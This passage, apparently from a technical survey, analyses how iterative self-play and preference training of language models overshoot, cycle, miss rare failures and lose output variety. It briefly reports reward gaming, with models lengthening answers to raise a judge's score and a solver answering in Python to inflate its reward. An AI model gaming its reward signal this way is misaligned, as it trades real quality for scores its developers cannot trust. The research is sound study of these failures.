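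SPIN's loss compares answers in pairs, but pairing alone does not prevent circling. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a GAN with a paired loss circles in exactly the same way in this two-parameter game. SPIN, however, has no separate discriminator, and its scores return to zero at the start of each round, so no steep slope remains to carry the model past its target. SPIN can still overshoot if a single round changes the model too much.

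Self-play in games can also cycle because no single strategy is best. An agent trained only to beat its last version at rock-paper-scissors can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, ending where it started even though each version beat the one before. This cannot happen in SPIN, where the human answer always wins, but it can happen when a judge compares the model's own answers.

### Fixed human answers and steps that are too large

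Chen and colleagues calculated where a SPIN round would end if training minimised the loss exactly. Their Theorem 5.4 states that with the logistic loss, and if the model can represent the result, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The best score for telling human answers from generated ones is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$, plus a constant. SPIN defines the score as $\lambda\log(p_{t+1}/p_t)$, so the model's log-probabilities have to move by $1/\lambda$ times the first log-ratio.

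Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{data}}$ and taking logarithms gives a rule, derived here from the theorem, for how the error changes from round to round:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\log\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so with two possible answers, A and B, it cancels if we define the error as the model's log-odds of A minus the human log-odds of A. Suppose humans give A half the time and the model gives it 60% of the time. The error is then $\log1.5\approx0.41$, and exact training would change the model's probability of A as follows.

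| $\lambda$ | Error multiplied by | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.025 | nearly 1 |

The error shrinks when $\lambda$ is above $\tfrac12$. At one half, the model alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, and below that the swings grow. Chen and colleagues take their theorem as confirmation that SPIN naturally converges to the human distribution, since the update raises probabilities that are too low and lowers those that are too high. The update does move them in the right direction, but when $\lambda$ is small it moves them much too far.

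They used $\lambda=0.1$ for the first three rounds (their appendix calls it $\beta$), so training to the exact minimum should have made the model swing wildly. It did not, presumably because training stopped far short of the minimum. The first round consisted of two passes through 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 updates, at a peak learning rate of only $5\times10^{-7}$. The data also could not determine the exact minimum, because it contained only a tiny fraction of the possible long answers.

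Stopping early helps because the model passes the human distribution on its way to the minimum. In the example, the human distribution is a tenth of the way there, measured in log-odds, so a model that covers less than a fifth of the distance ends up closer to the human answers than it began. The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. It starts at 0.6931, is 0.6912 when the model matches the human answers, and can fall to 0.6831, so about four fifths of the possible decrease comes after the match.

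Benchmark scores in the first round suggest that real training was less sensitive than this. When Chen and colleagues trained for more than two passes, the scores improved only modestly and then stayed about level. If the model had been overshooting its target, its scores might have fallen, though benchmarks could easily miss a change in how often it uses a particular kind of answer.

SPIN cut the learning rate to $1\times10^{-7}$ for the last two rounds and also raised $\lambda$ to 5 for the final one. With $\lambda$ at 5, even exact training would remove only a fifth of the remaining error. These settings are sensible protection against overshooting, but they weaken the case that SPIN had reached its limit. The average score rose by 0.19 points in the final round, and that round's settings would have kept the change small even if there was more to learn.

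### Preferences that run in a circle

When a judge ranks the model's own answers, the behaviour of training depends on whether the preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Bradley–Terry model guarantees transitivity by giving each answer a single score. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

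Many researchers treat such cases as a game between two language models, in which each wins by writing the answer that the judge prefers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. This model would give each of the three answers above a probability of one third.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approach this equilibrium with the update

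$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(y)}$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the answer's win rate against the current model and $\eta$ sets the step size. If the win rates were fixed scores, repeating this update would concentrate probability on the best answer. Here they change with the model.

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.60 for C. With $\eta=1$, the probabilities become 0.523, 0.257 and 0.220. C grows by the largest proportion because it beats A, which the model writes most often. As C becomes common, B wins more often, and once B is common, A does.

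With very small steps, this process circles the equilibrium without getting closer. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the gains and losses in log-probability cancel and the product of the probabilities stays the same. That product is 0.030 at the start and would have to be 0.037 at the equilibrium. With larger steps the product falls (to 0.0296 after the single step above), so the model spirals outwards, as the GAN did with simultaneous updates.

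### Getting the last model to settle

Wu and colleagues' self-play preference optimization (SPPO) has a guarantee for the average of the models from all rounds. If $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, the best opponent's advantage over this average shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. The average can be good even if no single model is. In the three-answer example, the average over a full circle is the even mix, but an opponent that always writes C beats the model at the starting point 60% of the time.

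Using the average would mean storing every model and picking one at random for each answer. Wu and colleagues instead evaluated individual models, and they ran three rounds with $\eta=1000$, far from the settings in the theorem. With this $\eta$, the training target for an answer that beats 60% of the others is a gain of $1000\times0.1=100$ in log-probability, which would take a long answer from −200 to −100. As in SPIN, they stopped each round well before the model could fit such targets, carrying forward the model from the first pass through that round's prompts.

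In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee about the last model by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which they call a magnet. The penalty turns the circle into an inward spiral, much as the slope penalty does in a GAN. With a small enough step size $\eta$ and a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the distance to the end point shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$ per step. However, that end point is the equilibrium of the penalized game, and it lies too close to the reference model.

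The method therefore updates the reference periodically, after many steps. Each new reference is closer to the true equilibrium than the last, so the penalty distorts the result less each time, and in theory the last model converges. Updating the reference every time the model changes would remove the pull that stops the model from cycling.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, prove a similar result and test several methods on a game with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The judge prefers $b$ to $a$ and $c$ to $b$ 90% of the time, and $a$ to $c$ 80% of the time. At the equilibrium, each answer's share is proportional to how far the preference between the other two exceeds 50%. For $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn, that margin is 40, 30 and 40 percentage points, which gives shares of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All methods started from shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

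- Repeated DPO jumped between extremes, with almost all the probability on one answer at a time.
- SPPO and repeated IPO, which uses a squared loss on preference pairs, cycled around the equilibrium.
- INPO, which adds a penalty towards a fixed reference, settled at a point away from the equilibrium.
- COMAL, which solves the penalised game and then renews the reference, reached the equilibrium.

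Liu and colleagues explain that DPO jumps between answers because each round moves almost all the probability to one answer, another answer beats it in the next batch of comparisons, and the model switches. The switch requires enough samples to include the rarer answers, and the experiment had enough. A language model that has almost stopped writing an answer may never sample it again, and would then keep almost all its probability on one answer.

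### Older opponents and fixed references

If the latest checkpoint is an unstable opponent, developers can train against an average of several. Fictitious play, a method from game theory, trains each player against the average of its opponent's past strategies. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* tested three changes to SPIN: fictitious play, drawing negatives from several past checkpoints, and penalizing movement away from the base model. It reports that mixing checkpoints and adding the penalty both improved performance, and that fictitious play gave promising results. These benchmark results do not show that the changes worked by stopping a cycle.

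The earlier rule for the error shows what mixing should do. Suppose half the negatives come from the current checkpoint and half from the one before, as in SPIN's official code. If $e_t$ is the error in log-odds and the errors are small, exact training gives approximately

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,(e_t+e_{t-1})$$

With mixing, the swings at $\lambda=0.1$ grow by a factor of about 2.2 per round instead of 9, but the threshold for stability is still $\lambda=\tfrac12$. In the example that starts at 0.6, the second round takes the model to 0.986 instead of almost 1. At $\lambda=1$, mixing slows convergence. Exact training reaches the target in one round without mixing, but with it the model overshoots a few times as the error shrinks, because the older negatives keep pushing after the current model is already right.

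A penalty towards the base model can stabilise training completely, but at a price. If $\kappa$ is its strength and SPIN's usual penalty towards the last checkpoint stays in place, the same kind of calculation gives

$$e_{t+1}=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,e_t+\kappa\,e_0}{\lambda+\kappa}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$, the model's probability of A goes from 0.6 to 0.509, 0.584 and 0.523, then settles at 0.55, which is halfway between the base model and the human answers in log-odds. INPO had the same problem in the three-answer game. Wang and colleagues also found that keeping the reference fixed gave clearly worse results than renewing it.

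Keeping the opponent fixed as well caused a different problem. On a safety test with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, three rounds of Wang and colleagues' method lowered an automatic harm score from 6.4 to −11.4. With the same number of prompts but no self-play, the score fell only to −4.2. They attribute the smaller drop to overfitting to one opponent.

Old negatives may also prevent forgetting, the return of a mistake that training had removed. In SPIN's exact solution, an answer that humans never give drops to zero probability and cannot come back. In real training, a mistake that becomes rare disappears from the new negatives, and lowering the probability of other answers can make it more probable again. Replaying the old negative helps keep its probability low. The gains from using the initial model's answers in T-SPIN and in self-rewarding training fit this explanation, but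 those answers also gave a clearer contrast in quality, which could also explain the gains.

One of SPIN's published examples looks like a partial relapse. The question is how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours, and the dataset's answer is a disclaimer about having no current data. After each of the first two rounds, the model gave a similar disclaimer and no growth rates. After the third, it still began with the disclaimer but gave precise rates of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the region, citing a 2019 report. The first round had removed this kind of precision from its answer about Southampton commuters. With only one sample per round, though, the change could easily be due to chance.

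### How much cycling language models show

A model is cycling if it returns to earlier behaviour, or if an earlier version beats a later one that had beaten the versions in between. A falling benchmark score does not show this. SPIN's later declines, for example, could come from noise or overfitting.

Wu and colleagues compared three methods on Mistral 7B Instruct over three rounds, with a small preference model called PairRM as the judge. PairRM compares answers directly instead of giving each a score, so its preferences can be intransitive. The table shows win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

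| Round | Repeated DPO | Repeated IPO | SPPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 28.5 |

The declines for DPO and IPO are weak evidence of cycling. IPO's answers grew 63% longer between the first and third rounds, which suggests that the model was learning to raise its PairRM score by writing longer answers. Wu and colleagues also saw steady gains from SPPO, even though it cycles in the three-answer game. Three rounds may be too few to complete a cycle, and early stopping keeps each step small.

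Yuan and colleagues evaluated self-rewarding training partly by comparing each model with its predecessor. A model that kept cycling through the same behaviours could pass that test every time. However, the three successive models also won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, without length correction. Their answers more than doubled in length, so some of the gain may reflect the evaluator's bias towards long answers, but the scores show no sign of a return to earlier behaviour.

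Liu and colleagues ran a much longer test, training Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 42 rounds of about 10,000 prompts each. The model wrote five answers per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the best and worst. Repeated IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind as its answers grew rapidly longer. INPO's win rates began to fall after about 30 rounds, while COMAL's kept rising until about round 36. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or overfitted.

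The comparisons between the best checkpoints look transitive. COMAL beat both versions of INPO, the INPO version with the weaker penalty beat the one with the stronger penalty, and all three beat repeated IPO. A single score per model could produce that order. This judge's preferences therefore showed no sign of the cycles the theory describes, but the comparison covers only one checkpoint per method, so it cannot rule out a cycle within a training run.

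COMAL's advantage is also small in the most important comparison, against the better version of INPO. It won 51.3% of the time on 805 prompts, and chance alone could easily explain the difference from 50%. Liu and colleagues also reduced the size of the training steps when they renewed the reference, so the benefit may not come from the renewal alone.

The pattern most like a cycle in a real model appeared in the independent test of SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B, where average answer length fell by a third, recovered and then fell again. Overshooting at small $\lambda$ would produce such swings, but four numbers from one run are weak evidence. A better test would sample many answers after every round, track how often a few specific habits appear in them and in the human answers, and repeat the run at $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. If overshooting is the cause, the frequencies should alternate between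 above and below the human level, and the swings should largely disappear at $\lambda=1$.

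## What sampling never reaches: unseen failures and lost variety

A judge can reject only what the model writes, and replaying old negatives brings back only mistakes the model has already made. Some failures never appear among the training samples, so training cannot directly make them less likely, though users may still encounter them. The model can also lose good answers. Once it stops writing an answer, that answer no longer appears as a positive, and training on the model's own output includes no example that would restore it.

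### A mode behind a barrier

Contrastive divergence provides the clearest example of how a failure can stay hidden. Suppose there are three possible outputs in a row, A, B and C, and a Markov chain that can move only between neighbours. All the data are at A. The model gives A and C a probability of almost one half each, and gives B, the barrier between them, only 0.000001. Almost half of the model's probability is therefore at C, where there are no data.

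At each step, the chain proposes a move left or right with equal chance. It accepts a move to a less probable output with a chance equal to the new output's probability divided by the current one's, which is 0.000002 for a move from A to B. A has no left neighbour, so the chain leaves A only about once in a million steps, and it cannot get from A to C in one step. The table compares the exact likelihood gradient for each output's log-score with the average CD-1 update.

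| Output | Data | Model | Exact gradient | CD-1 update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.000001 |
| B | 0 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 | −0.000001 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

CD-1 never lowers the score of C, but it does lower the score of B, which makes the barrier slightly harder to cross. Taking ten steps instead of one hardly helps, since the chain would end at C only 4.5 times in a million. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) calls such regions "unnoticed empty modes" and suggests occasional long sampling runs from a broad range of starting points.

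Persistent chains help because they do not return to the data after each update. In this example, a chain takes about two million steps on average to get from A to C, so with 100 chains the first arrives after roughly 20,000 updates. It then stays for a long time, because the barrier is just as hard to cross in the other direction, and each update while it is there lowers C's probability. But persistent chains can also get stuck. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) shows a case where they cover only some of the model's modes, so the learned density is still wrong.

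Tempering lowers the barrier by raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results. At $T=10$, the probability of B rises from one in a million to 12%, and the chain gets from A to C in about 17 steps. Researchers can then pass the states it finds to a chain at the normal temperature, using an acceptance rule that keeps the overall distribution correct. Desjardins, Courville and colleagues (2010), in *Tempered Markov Chain Monte Carlo for training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that ordinary chains often represent a trained model's modes very poorly. Salakhutdinov (2009), in *Learning in Markov Random Fields using Tempered Transitions*, showed that tempering helps a chain explore distributions with many separate modes.

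### Rare failures in exact samples

A language model with these three probabilities would write C in half of its samples, because it draws each answer independently and has no barrier to cross. SFT would lower C's probability even without sampling C, because its update follows the exact gradient in the table.

DPO has less of this protection. If training can adjust each answer's logit independently, the odds between a failure and a good answer stay the same when neither is in the training pair. Real models share parameters across answers, so training against one insult probably makes other insults less likely too. But shared parameters can also make a failure more likely, as happened when refusal training reduced refusals.

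Even with exact sampling, some failures are too rare to show up. If a failure has probability $p$ in each sample, $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

A round of SPIN draws 50,000 answers. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 0.7% chance of not appearing in that round, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing. Developers would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure at least once. A service that answers ten million similar requests would produce it about 100 times.

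Common sampling settings make rare answers even rarer. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) built their training pairs from samples at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%, and discards the rest. If the next token has three options with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, these settings remove the third. A failure that begins with that token would reach one in 25 users who sample from the full distribution, but could never appear in the training data.

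The mismatch disappears if users get the same truncated distribution, although anyone who runs an open model can choose other sampling settings. Truncation also helps training by keeping out the very improbable negatives that cause squeezing.

### Estimating failures that have not appeared

A language model can give the exact probability of any particular text, including one it has never written. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to estimate risks that a small test would miss. For each prompt, they measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output and converted it to a score

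$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They assume that the highest score in a set of prompts rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 produces the harmful output with a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 with at least $10^{-4}$. This tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases take it to −2.7 and then −1.8. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the output about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst in a test of 1,000.

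Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

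The forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the test prompts, and in most experiments the researchers looked for one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched for a keyword, which covers more wordings but takes far more compute. Forecasting a failure also does not remove it, but developers could use the scores to find the riskiest prompts, sample thousands of extra answers to them, and train against the failures they find.

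### Prompts that training leaves out

Sampling more answers does not reveal a failure if the prompts that trigger it are missing from the training set. Suppose a model fails half the time on a kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of what users ask. A training set of 50,000 typical prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such request. In that case, the model could write 32 answers to every prompt, 1.6 million in all, without showing the failure.

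A common remedy is to have a model write prompts that are likely to draw bad answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both challenger and solver. It was rewarded as challenger for writing prompts that it then answered badly, and as solver for answering well. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct this way without any existing prompts. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, where an equally good model would win a third, lose a third and tie the rest. Reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts gave almost the same result, 40.9%.

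In some runs, though, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python because this raised its score. Adding a second score for the quality of the prompt and the answer prevented this. The challenger also looks only for answers that the reward model scores low, so it may never find a failure that the reward model scores highly.

Generated prompts can also cover a narrow range of topics. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 prompts each and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples to work from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the other two models scored lower. A method that drew on a whole pool of 175 existing instructions produced the most varied set, which scored 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself.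 These scores measure variety of meaning, and a varied set can still leave out the requests that cause failures.

Prompts may also repeat from round to round. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another solves them. R-Zero penalises similar questions within a batch, but the question writer can return to the same kinds of question in later batches. It can also change the story while keeping the mathematics, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with R-Zero, its average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1, then fell back towards its starting level by the fifth round.

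R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. Another model translates each question into a short program so that R-Diverse can compare the mathematics instead of the wording. The same Qwen3 model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Old questions also made up 30% of the solver's training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on them again.

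### How good answers disappear

DPO's exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO therefore does nothing to restore a good answer that is already rare in the reference model.

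Small differences in reward can have large effects. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by $e\approx2.7$. If every round uses the latest model as the new reference, these factors compound to $e^5\approx148$ after five rounds. A judge that slightly prefers one kind of story could therefore almost eliminate another kind that is nearly as good.

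Training on the model's own samples can hardly bring back an answer that has become rare. If the model samples four candidates per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears for only about one prompt in 2,500. SPIN is better protected because it uses the human answers as positives in every round, even if the model no longer writes anything like them.

Experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) are consistent with this kind of build-up. They ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tracked how strongly the model showed four traits. When each cycle continued from the previous model, two of the traits generally grew stronger, some runs ended at an extreme, and sentences became much shorter. The traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

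Not every theory predicts a loss of variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that, on problems with several correct solutions, STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, favours whichever solution starts out most likely until it dominates. DPO instead evens out the probabilities of the preferred solutions. This preserves the solutions the model already gives but does not encourage new approaches.

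### Measured losses over repeated training

Qin and colleagues measured variety directly during repeated preference training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, then ran six rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem, an automatic check marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final result, and the model was trained on up to five pairs per problem using DPO with an added SFT term. The variety of correct solutions fell by 43.8% on the easiest problems, which the model already solved at least 80% of the time, and by 19.7% on the hardest, which it solved less than 20% of the time.

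Variety fell even more among incorrect solutions, by 53.4% on the easiest problems and 25.0% on the hardest. Later rounds therefore had a narrower range of mistakes to use as negatives.

First-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on grade-school problems and by 2 to 4 points on harder ones, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts hardly changed. This agrees with *Progress or Regress?* (2024), which compared models from successive rounds of self-improvement. Given enough attempts, the first round's model could solve nearly all the problems that later models had learned to solve at the first attempt. Repeated training mostly increased the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce.

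Training on fresh samples may increase the loss of variety. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. DPO rewarded only the correct format, regardless of the name, city or occupation. They then drew 10,000 outputs from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. The table gives the average over the three attributes, and the last column converts it into a number of different values.

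| Model | Valid outputs | Different values, share of valid outputs | Different values, number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the share but almost doubled the number of different values, because far more of the outputs were usable. Online DPO lowered both. Since the reward did not depend on names, cities or jobs, chance differences between samples may have built up as the model trained on its own increasingly uniform output. All the training used a single prompt, which probably made the effect much larger than in ordinary preference training.

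### Is preference training to blame?

SFT can remove more variety than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, DPO removed 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the version that answers directly, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23%, and reinforcement learning 5%.

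The reasoning model's SFT data came from only two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased that model's variety. However, Olmo 3's DPO pairs came largely from outside models, so these results provide little evidence about self-generated negatives.

The same researchers found a similar dependence on earlier training in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. After SFT, its summaries scored 0.46 for variety of meaning, and DPO lowered this to 0.24. When the model was first given SFT on news articles, the score was 0.30 with or without DPO.

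Some loss of variety is intended, because training removes wrong answers, which also add variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable conclusion by counting only usable answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted two working programs as distinct if they produced different outputs on the same inputs. Models with preference training repeated themselves more among their working programs, but they wrote so many more working programs that they still produced more distinct ones than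 SFT or base models did. By this measure, a model that wrote 80 working programs in 100 attempts, 40 of them distinct, would offer more variety than one that wrote 20, all distinct.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also reports a benefit of fine-tuning. A given increase in uncertainty about the next token increased variety of meaning much more in fine-tuned models than in base models. The remaining uncertainty is therefore more useful, but a fine-tuned model may have much less of it.

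Variety matters most when developers draw many answers and pick the best or the most common. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of algebra problems at the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7 points for the other. In reinforcement learning experiments, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as a model settled on fixed answers to the problems it had solved, its attempts at unsolved problems also became less varied. A model that repeats one failed approach is less likely to produce a correct solution that can serve as the preferred example in training.

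### Choosing pairs that protect variety

Lanchantin and colleagues changed how DPO chooses its pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method puts the answers with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
3. The most unusual answer in the high-scoring group becomes the positive.
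4. The most typical answer in the low-scoring group becomes the negative.

An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains words that are rare in the pool, or if another model rates it as different. In the task of inventing people, the online version that used word frequencies produced about 5,400 different values per attribute, compared with 850 for online DPO, and 99.8% of its outputs were valid. Every valid output had the same reward on this task, so most pairs rejected a common answer that was as good as the accepted one. These rejections are deliberate false negatives, and they do little harm when the aim is to make equally good answers equally likely.

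When answers vary in quality, increasing variety can lower average quality. In a test where models suggested five words for a story, one setting of DivPO gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, but the average quality score fell by 6.4%. A stricter definition of the high-scoring group reduces this loss of quality but also gives less variety.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) changes what the model compares, training it to prefer a list of answers that express the same meaning in different words over a list of repetitive ones. The method in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* gives the largest relative increases in probability to correct answers that the reference model rarely writes.

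Qin and colleagues kept the standard loss but chose more varied training examples. Their method, DIVE, pools new answers with those from all earlier rounds, discards extreme outliers, and then repeatedly picks the answer that adds the most variety to those already chosen. Keeping old answers worked better than drawing the same number of new ones in each round, which suggests that new samples cannot easily recover variety lost early on.

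With 50 samples per problem, DIVE raised the variety of correct solutions by 43% on grade-school mathematics and by 20% on the harder problems, compared with ordinary repeated training. First-attempt accuracy rose slightly on both. The solutions differed more in wording and apparent meaning, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts fell from 97.5% to 97.2% on the easier set and from 60.6% to 58.6% on the harder one.
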